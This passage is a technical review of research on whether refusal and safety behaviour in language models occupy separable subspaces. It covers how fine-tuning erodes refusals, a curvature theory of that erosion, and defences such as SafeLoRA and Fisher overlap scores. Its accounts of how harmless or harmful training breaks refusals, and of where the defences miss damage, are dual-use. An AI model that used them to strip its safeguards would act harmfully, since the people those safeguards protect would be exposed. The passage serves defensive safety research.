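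The safety region may also not be well defined. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied each of four published methods for finding safety regions to ten different sets of harmful requests. If the region is a property of the model, every set should lead to roughly the same one. They measured overlap as the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell when the team removed components also needed for ordinary tasks, for example from 0.29 to 0.18 for one method on Llama 2. The team could not reproduce the results of the fourth method, which looks for whole layers.

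Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable region. But overlap across ten sets at once is a strict test. If ten equally large regions share a common core and nothing else, a score of 0.29 means that the core makes up 80% of each region, and a score of 0.18 still means 69%. The core would be smaller if the remaining parts also overlapped. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost no weights. The scores are therefore consistent with a substantial shared core, some of which also serves general ability.

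*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that something related to safety is separable. In aligned models, the ability to write harmful answers depended on a sparse set of weights that ordinary tasks mostly didn't need. Without those weights, models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. Models without alignment training showed much less separation. Because this result is about producing harmful answers rather than deciding to refuse, the weights that support refusals may be more widely shared.

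### Building a candidate subspace

Methods that try to protect safety during fine-tuning often look for directions instead of individual weights. They start from the difference between an aligned model and the base model it came from:

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

Singular value decomposition ranks the output directions of this alignment update by strength. The k strongest directions form the columns of a matrix U and span the candidate safety subspace. The matrix P = UUᵀ splits any later update Δ into PΔ, the part inside the subspace, and Δ − PΔ, the part outside it.

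This subspace is built from the strongest changes made during alignment, which should include refusals because developers add them at that stage. But those changes also include everything else the model learned in post-training, so the subspace could easily contain directions for doing math. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025), Llama-2 7B solved 5% of GSM8K problems before alignment and 20% after it, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B went from 21% to 47%.

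Ponkshe and colleagues therefore built a second candidate by training base models only on BeaverTails question-and-answer pairs labeled safe. This should isolate safety better, but the training didn't produce very safe models. Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. Not finding safety directions in such a weak safety update is weak evidence about whether they exist in a well-aligned model.

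The four experiments used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. All the updates came from full fine-tuning, not adapters.

### Keeping only the part inside the subspace

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain more of the harmful update than of the math update.

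They measured this with the energy-kept ratio, the share of an update's squared Frobenius norm that survives projection:

energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

For an update unrelated to the subspace, the expected ratio is the share of directions kept. The measured ratio rose linearly with the number of directions for both harmful and math updates, and random subspaces gave the same result. Neither kind of update was concentrated in the strongest alignment directions.

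However, equal energy still led to different effects on behavior. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, either the strongest alignment directions or random ones. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after math training. GPT-4o-mini judged the harmfulness score, which is measured on AdvBench after harmful training.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after training | Accuracy, strongest / random quarter | Harmfulness score, before and after training | Harmfulness score, strongest / random quarter |
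|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.40 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally more sensitive to changes along the strongest alignment directions than to equally large changes in other directions, whether the training data teach math or harmful answers. This makes sense because post-training makes its largest changes where they improve the model's answers, and later training on any question-and-answer task probably relies on many of the same features.

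The two smallest models fit this explanation well. In each, the strongest quarter preserved at least roughly twice as much of both changes as a random quarter did. The other three fit less well, because the strongest directions clearly outperformed random ones only in preserving harmfulness. In Llama-2 7B, the strongest directions preserved 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions, but 40% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 30%. In Qwen-2.5 7B, they had no advantage in accuracy. The accuracy gains were small and affected by rounding, so this is only a hint that the subspace contains something more specific to safety. But the results don't support the stronger claim that the strongest directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally.

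A quarter of all directions is also too many to count as a small safety subspace. When only the strongest 1% of directions (about 40) were kept in Llama-2 7B, the harmfulness score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81, possibly because so little of the update was left. A fairer test of a small subspace would scale the remaining part back up to the original update's size.

### Removing the subspace after contaminated training

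Protecting an adapter would require removing the part of its update that lies inside the safety subspace and keeping the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this on models trained on 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples. If the safety subspace were separable, this would remove most of the harmful behavior while keeping most of the math ability.

They report that accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the strongest alignment directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness by a similar amount. By this result, an adapter that avoided the alignment directions would learn less than one that avoided random directions, and would be no safer.

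The detailed tables for this experiment appear to cover the reverse operation, keeping the chosen directions. The scores suggest this because they are close to the aligned model's when 1% of directions are kept and closer to the fine-tuned model's when 99% are kept. Read that way, the tables mostly support the same conclusion. In Llama-2 7B, keeping the strongest half of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.25 and a harmfulness score of 2.15, the same scores as keeping the strongest half of a random matrix's directions. Qwen-2.5 7B is again an exception, with a harmfulness score of 1.55 for its strongest quarter and 1.40 for a random quarter, at equal accuracy.

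After projection, the two smaller Qwen models' scores on a broad knowledge test stayed stable, and the models refused only about 3% to 6% of harmless requests. Incoherence or excessive caution therefore doesn't explain the results.

Neither projection experiment reports how math training alone affected refusals. They tested whether harmful learning can be separated from useful learning, not whether the damage from benign fine-tuning can be separated from the task it teaches. That damage might be easier to separate, since a model can learn math without losing its refusals.

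### Comparing updates with one another

Safety directions might not be among the strongest alignment directions. In a third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for them without fixing a candidate subspace in advance. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should appear as directions shared by those two updates but not by the math update.

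For each pair of updates, they took the strongest output directions needed to reach a chosen share of each update's squared norm. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are those directions, k₁ and k₂ in number, the subspace overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two sets of directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Random sets of k₁ and k₂ directions in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which is about 0.05 for sets of 100 and 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

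Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the math and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. In the team's own safety-trained models, the math and safety updates overlapped most.

The result for the aligned models may partly reflect how they were trained. The math and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same optimizer and learning rate, while Meta and Alibaba produced the alignment updates through much longer and more varied training. Similar training could change the weights in similar ways regardless of the content of the data. This explains the result for the safety-trained models less well, because the safety and harmful examples came from the same collection, so their updates might have been expected to overlap most.

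The measure also compares entire sets of dominant directions. If safety depended on five directions out of several hundred, strong agreement on those five would barely change the score. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large safety subspace that dominates the updates, but it could miss a small one.

### Overlapping activations can still be separable

The fourth experiment examined activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next while the model processes text, rather than weights. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, then compared the dominant directions of the activations with the same overlap measure. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the math problems. Ponkshe and colleagues took this as further evidence that safety has no subspace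 of its own.

The fourth experiment can't show that harmful and harmless requests are linearly inseparable. Its result and that of Cao and colleagues, whose linear classifiers separated the two almost perfectly even after fine-tuning, can both be true. Subspace overlap depends on which directions the activations use, while a classifier depends on where the groups lie along those directions. For example, two groups of points on opposite sides of a line in a plane can each span the whole plane. Their subspace overlap is then 1, even though the line separates them perfectly.

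Whether safety has its own directions may also depend on model size. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that positive and negative emotions form separate clusters in the final layer of models with more than 3,000 activation dimensions, but overlap in smaller models. The paper tested emotion instead of safety because the smaller models had no aligned versions. Of the five models that Ponkshe and colleagues studied, only Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-2 7B have more than 3,000 activation dimensions.

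### Refusal directions and their drift

The strongest evidence for safety-related directions comes from activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction, which researchers estimate as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, though the directions for safety-related refusals were more like one another than like those for other categories, such as requests beyond the model's abilities.

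Fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, recomputed the refusal direction after each stage, and measured its cosine similarity to the original. It drifted in all three models, strongly in the deeper layers and fastest during the first pass through the data.

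To test whether drift contributes to the loss of safety, they added a penalty to training:

loss = task loss + α Σ |r·x − r·x₀|

Here r is the original refusal direction, x is an activation during training, x₀ is the same activation before training, and α sets the strength of the penalty (unrelated to LoRA's alpha). Setting α to 0.1 or 0.2 reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting task performance. Values of 1 or 2 protected safety further but reduced task performance.

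This is better evidence than a correlation, because Du and colleagues intervened on the direction and safety improved. A control that applies the same penalty to a random direction would make the evidence stronger, since any penalty that holds activations in place might also reduce the damage. The drawback at high settings suggests that the refusal direction has some other uses.

Cao and colleagues measured where in the input the change occurs. A chat model processes the request, then a few fixed formatting tokens, and then starts its answer. The classifiers that worked as well as before took their input from the last token of the request. At the last formatting token, just before the answer, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other models. Models whose compliance with harmful requests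 had risen more kept less separation there (rank correlation −0.87).

Some of this change is unrelated to safety. A classifier for request length also got worse at the last formatting token, keeping 58% of its separation in models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others. Fine-tuning teaches a model how to begin its answers, so it is bound to alter the activations there. But the harmfulness measure tracked refusals much more closely than the length measure did.

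Cao and colleagues also fitted a new classifier to each fine-tuned model. At the last formatting token, it recovered 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the old classifier. Fine-tuning may therefore have moved some of the information to a different direction rather than erasing it, and the later layers might no longer respond to it there with a refusal.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reach a similar conclusion from how easily refusals return. Benign fine-tuning on 100 examples broke refusals in Llama and Qwen models, but training on ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. They argue that fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns a recognized harm into a refusal. To support this, they copied the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing.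 This is weaker evidence for a late disruption than it looks, because the final layer's activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would transfer the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

### Guard models

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, claim to have found a safety subspace that benign fine-tuning destroys. They studied three guard models, which other systems use to screen requests for harmful content. They trained rank-8 adapters for these models on 2,000 Alpaca examples and compared the final layer's activations for harmful and harmless prompts before and after training.

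| Guard model | Refusal rate, before and after | Distance between average harmful and harmless activations |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% → 0% | 12.19 → 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% → 15% | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 11.03 → 7.94 |

They call the Granite result a complete collapse of the model's safety geometry and attribute it to the model concentrating safety in a few directions. A numerical failure could explain the result at least as well as a loss of safety. Benign training might bring the two averages closer together, but it would be very unlikely to make them identical. Granite's similarity to its original activations also fell to exactly zero. Both results would be expected if every activation had become zero.

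The refusal rates are weak evidence too. They come from a keyword search of the answers to only 20 prompts. The search found a refusal in only 5% of the original LlamaGuard's answers and classed 90% as ambiguous, which suggests it was poorly suited to models built to classify requests. A larger test on four benchmarks is more convincing. In that test, WildGuard's rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning.

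Hossain and colleagues also found that much of the change in activations lay inside their safety subspace. The part inside was 0.51 to 0.77 times as long as the total change, compared with about 0.09 for 32 random directions out of 4,096. But they built the 32-direction subspace from the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations and the main directions of variation within each group. Most of those directions would carry large activations for any kind of text, so the result could mean that fine-tuning mostly changes the directions the model uses most. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same problem of sensitivity without specificity in weights.

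### What an adapter can avoid

A direction in activations doesn't correspond to a fixed set of weights, which is the main reason these results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose r is the refusal direction at some layer, and an adapter changes a matrix that writes directly to that layer's activations. For an input x, the adapter's contribution along r is

r · (BAx) = (rᵀB)(Ax)

If every column of B is perpendicular to r, this is always zero, so the adapter can't write along the refusal direction at that point. The restriction removes only one output direction out of thousands, so the adapter could still learn almost anything. But it doesn't protect refusals from indirect effects. The adapter can change other activations, which may cause later layers to write less along r even though their own weights haven't changed.

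*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) illustrates the difference with another failure, in which training on narrowly bad data makes a model misbehave broadly. Removing a small subspace from the activations during training cut the rate of broad misbehavior from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Removing the same small subspace from the weight gradients had almost no effect. Training could still produce the behavior through weight changes outside the subspace, even though the behavior depended on activations inside it.

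Ponkshe and colleagues similarly accept that researchers can find directions in a particular model's activations that strongly control refusal. But adapter methods such as SafeLoRA also assume that such directions form a subspace that belongs only to safety and stays valid as training changes the model, and Ponkshe and colleagues dispute this. The drift that Du and colleagues measured supports their view that the subspace is not stable. A constraint based on the original refusal direction may become outdated during training, unless the constraint keeps that direction from moving.

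The direction of an update matters even without a separable safety subspace. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning a multilingual model raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points. Two random updates of the same size in every module each changed the rate by only 0.3 points, one up and one down. Kim and colleagues broke refusals with random noise, but their noise was large. At the size of an ordinary fine-tuning update, training damages safety more than a random change does. The trained update could be hitting directions specific to safety or directions on which most of the model's behavior depends, so this result doesn't show whether fine-tuning could avoid those directions and still learn its task well.

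Safety might also be separable in a way that linear tests miss. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety-related features are entangled in ordinary activations but become separable when a sparse autoencoder re-expresses those activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Safety might also lie in the sparse set of weights that Orgad and colleagues found, since individual weights scattered across a matrix don't generally form a small set of directions. The experiments on alignment updates tested only linear subspaces, so they don't rule out either possibility.

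Low rank alone doesn't stop an adapter from changing whatever refusals depend on. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca with rank-32 adapters and with full fine-tuning. The original model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of harmful requests. After 100 examples, the rate was 2.4% with the adapter and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000, it was 44.8% with the adapter and 71.2% with full fine-tuning. With an adapter, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 9.1% after 5,000 examples. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapters, because full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples also reduced Llama's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to guessing. But Llama with the adapter still scored 65.3% on that test, even though it had lost much of its safety behavior by 5,000 examples.

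## A theory of how harmless training drifts into safety-sensitive directions

*Lost in Refusal* showed that a trained update can damage refusals far more than a random update of the same size, so something in ordinary training must move the weights in directions that refusals depend on. Springer and colleagues propose that the curvature of the task's loss does this, even when the first training steps avoid those directions. They argue that harmless fine-tuning then damages safety at a predictable rate.

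### What a random update would do

The theory measures damage as the drop in the average log-probability of safe answers, which is related to the refusal rate but isn't the same thing. For a small update, the damage is approximately

damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here Δ is the change in the model's weights, written as one long vector, and F is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. Moving the weights a distance s along an eigenvector causes ½λs² of damage. The d directions with the largest eigenvalues form the sensitive subspace.

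In the null model, the update Δ points in a random direction in n-dimensional space, and about d/n of its squared length falls inside the d-dimensional sensitive subspace. For a model with 8 billion weights and a subspace of 8,000 dimensions, that share is one in a million, so the part inside the subspace is a thousandth as long as the whole update. If the sensitive directions are equally sharp and all the others are flat, the random update does a millionth as much damage as an update of the same length that lies entirely inside the subspace.

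The expected damage from a random update depends only on the average of all n eigenvalues, so concentrating the same total curvature in fewer directions does not change it. Concentration matters only if training moves the weights along those directions more than a random update would.

If the initial gradient has a substantial component in the sensitive subspace, the weights drift into that subspace from the start, in proportion to the training time t, and the damage grows as t². Springer and colleagues call this the first-order regime. Training on openly harmful data probably falls in this regime. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ten harmful examples, the updates increasingly interfered with the directions that refusal depends on. The theory is about a less obvious case, in which the initial gradient almost misses the sensitive subspace but the model still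 loses its safety behavior.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues define this case by three properties, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. **Few sharp directions.** The d largest eigenvalues of F all exceed some positive value, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. **A nearly orthogonal start.** The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in the sensitive subspace when training begins.
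3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns toward the sensitive subspace. The turning is given by Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The part of Hg inside the subspace, weighted by the sharpness there, has at least some positive size γ.

A model with two weights shows how the coupling works. Suppose the task loss is −x + xy, safety depends only on y, and both weights start at zero. At the start, the loss falls as x increases and is flat in y, so training raises x and leaves y unchanged. Once x is above zero, the term xy gives the loss a slope in y, and training also lowers y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. The initial gradient therefore does not show that training will change y, the weight that safety depends on.

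### Why the damage would grow as the fourth power of time

The general argument treats training as gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Over a short time, the weights move by

Δ(t) ≈ −t g + ½t² Hg

The part of −t g inside the sensitive subspace is close to zero by assumption. The part of ½t² Hg inside it has a sharpness-weighted length of at least ½γt². Damage is half the square of that length, so

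damage ≥ ½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Drift thus grows as t², and damage grows as the square of drift, so damage follows the quartic law, t⁴. Doubling a short training time multiplies the quartic term by 16. In the two-weight model, if the sharpness in y is 8, the damage is about t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2. Since t includes the learning rate, doubling the rate for the same number of steps would have the same effect.

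Such a curve stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. Springer and colleagues use it to explain why refusals can seem to hold for several steps before they collapse. A quadratic curve, or any process with a threshold, could look similar on a graph of refusal rates.

### Gaps in the argument

The published proof doesn't quite establish the quartic lower bound on damage. It relies on an approximate formula for damage, whose error can grow as the cube of the distance the weights have moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the proof has to subtract an error of order t³. For short times t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the bound can be negative and therefore uninformative. A more careful proof might establish the quartic rate. If the initial direction has no first-order effect on the model's answers, the cubic error disappears, because damage to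 an optimal model can't be negative. Other terms of order t⁴ would remain, however, and they could add to the predicted damage or cancel some of it.

The law also holds only if the initial overlap is very small compared with the coupling. If the two-weight model has a slight initial slope that pushes y upward at 5% of the speed of x, then y is about 0.05t − t²/2, which rises at first and returns to zero at t = 0.1. The damage at that point is zero, not t⁴. Well before t = 0.1, the damage grows as t², as in the first-order regime.

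The theory also assumes that the starting model is already optimal for safety, meaning that its answers follow the ideal distribution exactly, so no small update could improve safety. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it still rules out improvement to first order. Real models start with room to improve. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, for instance, Qwen3-4B became much safer after training on math problems. In a model that isn't optimal, a drift of order t² would change safety by an amount of order t², for better or worse.

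Most fine-tuning also uses Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient. In the two-weight model, y has no gradient at the first step and only a tiny one at the second, but Adam moves it at about three quarters of full speed from the second step on. The drift in y is then roughly proportional to t, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 4 instead of 16. Adam could make early damage worse than the quartic law predicts, since t² is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

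Adapters also change the path of training. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix W, the first movement of W under gradient descent is proportional to −GAᵀA rather than −G, because B starts at zero and A is random. The adapter filters the gradient through r random input directions, so a gradient that was orthogonal to the sensitive subspace may no longer be orthogonal. The theory could be rewritten for A and B, but it does not currently predict how rank affects refusals.

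### What happens over a whole training run

The derivation covers only the beginning of training, and Springer and colleagues don't estimate how long that lasts. Results from Cao and colleagues rule out extrapolating the quartic law to ordinary training. They saved checkpoints while training adapters for 200 steps. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 percentage points, and 9 of those points had come by step 25. If the quartic law held for the whole run, the first eighth of training would produce 1/4,096 of the increase, or about 0.005 points. These results don't refute the theorem, which concerns short gradient flow, because the experiments used adapters and measured compliance rather than log-probability.

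Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded one run in more detail in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They trained a model on harmful data and took the resulting change in weights as a "danger direction". Then they trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved along that direction. A reward model scored the safety of the fine-tuned model's answers.

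The weights at first moved quickly along the danger direction, from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score fell from about 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score fell from 4.0 to below 1.0. Damage therefore grew faster than drift, which is consistent with damage depending on the square of the drift. However, the quartic law also predicts that drift accelerates, and here it slowed. The early movement along the danger direction also looks more like first-order overlap than a gradual turn, although a danger direction is not the same as the sensitive subspace of F.

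Much of the loss of safety behavior came early in Cao and colleagues' runs but late in Wang and colleagues' run. The models, training lengths and measures of safety all differed, so either pattern may be common.

### Is the damage inevitable?

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as inevitable and as an intrinsic property of gradient descent. Their mathematics shows at most that some damage occurs early in training if a model and a task satisfy all three properties. That damage could be too small to change a single refusal. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), who include Springer, are more cautious in an abstract that appears under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They write that the properties are "sufficient to guarantee degradation" and that protection based on the initial geometry "can fail".

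Nobody has shown that a real language model satisfies all three properties. Springer and colleagues measured only the concentration of the Fisher spectrum. They consider the coupling too expensive to compute and report no measurement of the initial overlap. Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence on the overlap. They ranked Alpaca examples by how similar their gradients were to the gradient of harmful training data. Training on the 100 least similar examples still raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Avoiding the harmful gradient reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, as curvature coupling would predict. But one average gradient represents a whole subspace poorly, and these examples may have overlapped with other sensitive directions from the start. With another ranking method and a model that had received extra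 safety training, the least similar examples did slightly more damage than random ones.

Springer and colleagues argue that keeping updates out of a fixed safety subspace offers only temporary protection, because curvature bends the path back in. This claim goes further than their theorem, which describes unconstrained training. If a defense removes the sensitive component from every step, the weights never enter the original subspace, however strong the coupling. In the two-weight model, for example, x can keep growing and the task loss can keep falling while y is held at zero. The argument does undermine relying only on a check of the gradient at the start of training.

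A fixed constraint could still fail if the sensitive subspace rotates as the weights change. An appendix to the paper allows for rotation, but the proof subtracts it from the drift as a term of order t². The quartic result then holds only if the coupling outweighs the rotation, and neither has been measured.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues start from the same quadratic formula and draw a more hopeful conclusion. All updates that do at most a chosen amount of damage ε form an ellipsoid around the starting weights, which extends √(2ε/λ) along an eigenvector with curvature λ. An update can therefore move 100 times farther in a direction with curvature 0.01 than in one with curvature 100. On this view, the practical question is whether the model can learn the task inside the ellipsoid, and the quartic law doesn't show whether it can.

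### Explanations that need no curvature

Side effects can also follow from first-order overlap. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves a lower bound on how much training a model on a few examples changes its outputs on other inputs. To fit the examples, the weights have to move some minimum distance. When training is short and the weights move little, nearly all of that movement lies in the space spanned by the gradients of the outputs on those examples. If every direction in that space also affects the outputs on other inputs, those outputs must change. The bound grows with the square of this overlap.

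According to this theory, a penalty on weight movement may not prevent side effects, because it doesn't necessarily change the directions in which the weights move. Kim and colleagues' weak results with such a penalty are consistent with this. The theory is limited, though, because its proof uses squared error rather than the usual loss for language models, and the experiments used linear and simple nonlinear models. The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows. It covers any change in output, including improvements, so it can explain why narrow training has broad effects but not why refusals in particular should suffer.

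*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes instead that harmless fine-tuning moves a model's weights along a persistent direction established early in training, partly undoing what the model learned later. If so, different harmless tasks should push the weights in a similar direction, whereas curvature coupling depends on the task.

### The Fisher spectrum of safety data

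Springer and colleagues tested whether safety has only a few sharp directions by computing gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails. They treated each weight matrix separately and compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection. For every type of weight matrix, the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fell off steeply.

Some of this concentration is guaranteed, because a Fisher matrix estimated from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the data. The steep decline among those 100 is more informative, but we can't tell whether it is specific to safety data without a comparison to other data.

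Guo and colleagues made that comparison using 100 harmful requests with refusals as the target answers and 100 science questions with correct answers. The table shows the share of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues that came from the largest one and from the five largest, for a Llama model before extra safety training.

| Part of the model | Top one, refusals | Top one, science | Top five, refusals | Top five, science |
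|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 29 | 0.626 | 0.143 | 0.756 | 0.397 |
| Layer 30 | 0.718 | 0.223 | 0.846 | 0.473 |
| Layer 31 | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.365 |
| All layers | 0.491 | 0.271 | 0.657 | 0.516 |

Both spectra are concentrated, but the refusal spectrum is more concentrated. The difference may reflect the form of the answers more than their connection to safety. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so their gradients should be similar, while the answers to science questions vary. Harmless questions that all have similar answers would be a better control.

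Guo and colleagues' other measurements fit the theory less well. Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues for refusals roughly 100-fold in most layers, so the aligned model was flatter than before. Full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised the sharpness of one matrix in the last layer 11.2-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals kept falling.

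Guo and colleagues see the sharpening as the reason refusals become fragile, but it could equally be a symptom of that fragility. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradients of the refusal's log-probability are close to zero, and they grow as refusal becomes less likely. In either case, an eleven-fold change after only 100 examples means that a Fisher matrix measured before training soon becomes a poor predictor of later damage.

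### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues also tested whether the Fisher matrix can identify dangerous fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they flattened the finished update into a vector, compressed it with the same random projection to give a vector v, and calculated

overlap score = vᵀFv

Apart from the factor of ½, this is the theory's estimate of the damage. A user can compute it before running any safety tests, but only after training, because the calculation uses the finished update.

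With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that Springer and colleagues considered dangerous from those they considered safe. The two sets of bad advice scored similarly to openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. The exception was the set of 100 Alpaca examples selected for their effect on refusals. Its score did not stand out clearly, even though training on it severely damaged both models. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples may explain this.

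That exception was only one miss in seven, but it matters because it was the clearest case of damage from harmless content. Training on math problems also left the fully fine-tuned Qwen model nearly as harmful as training on bad advice did, even though math problems belong to the ordinary group with low overlap. The score may therefore detect harmful content better than it detects the danger of benign fine-tuning. It also quadruples when an update doubles in size, so some of the differences between datasets could reflect how far training moved the weights.

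The random projection limits what the test can show about the null model. A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has 9 million entries, so a random update would put about one millionth of its squared length into a subspace of ten directions. After compression to 4,096 dimensions, the expected share is 10/4,096, or 0.24%, about 2,200 times larger. With that much overlap expected by chance, the test could easily miss a small but real overlap.

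With adapters, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that intruder dimensions shift the model's leading directions and make a Fisher matrix from before training less reliable. A result from Xie and Alanwar casts some doubt on this explanation. They found intruders in only 1% of the weight matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, using the same rank and α as Springer and colleagues' adapters and twice the learning rate of that group's Qwen runs. However, Springer and colleagues used a different Qwen model and different data, so intruders may have been more common in their runs.

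They also suggest that an adapter's form strengthens curvature coupling, which a first-order score would miss. But the score uses the finished update, which already contains any drift that curvature caused. It can miss changes in the Fisher matrix during training and damage from updates too large for the quadratic formula. Both problems could arise with or without intruders. Applying the score to the same adapters at reduced strength would help show whether update size is the problem, since the formula should become more accurate as the update shrinks.

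## Tests of adapters built to avoid safety-related directions

If refusals depend on particular directions, an adapter that leaves those directions alone should preserve refusals and still learn its task as well as an ordinary adapter. Several methods restrict adapters in this way, so their results can test the geometric explanation. But the restriction usually also makes the update smaller, and Kim and colleagues found that shrinking a finished update reduces unsafe answers without changing its directions. A convincing test would hold task performance equal and compare the restricted adapter with one that avoids random directions, or with an ordinary adapter whose update is scaled down to the same size.

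### Projecting a finished adapter

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects an adapter after training and needs no safety data. It treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Take the alignment update V (aligned weights minus base weights) and build a matrix P that projects onto its directions.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between the adapter's update Δ = BA and its projection PΔ.
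3. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace Δ with PΔ. Otherwise, leave Δ as it is.

For an exact orthogonal projection, the similarity between Δ and PΔ equals ‖PΔ‖/‖Δ‖, so with τ = 0.5, SafeLoRA's rule shortens every update it replaces by more than half.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with plain LoRA on four models and four tasks, choosing the most accurate checkpoint for each method. The table covers the two tasks with longer answers, where the safety judge is more reliable. Each cell gives the plain LoRA result first, then the SafeLoRA result.

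| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Unsafe answers after GSM8K | Science10k accuracy | Unsafe answers after Science10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8% → 32.7% | 11.2% → 7.2% | 55.4% → 47.4% | 10.8% → 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% → 79.1% | 8.5% → 6.9% | 75.3% → 76.8% | 14.2% → 8.3% |
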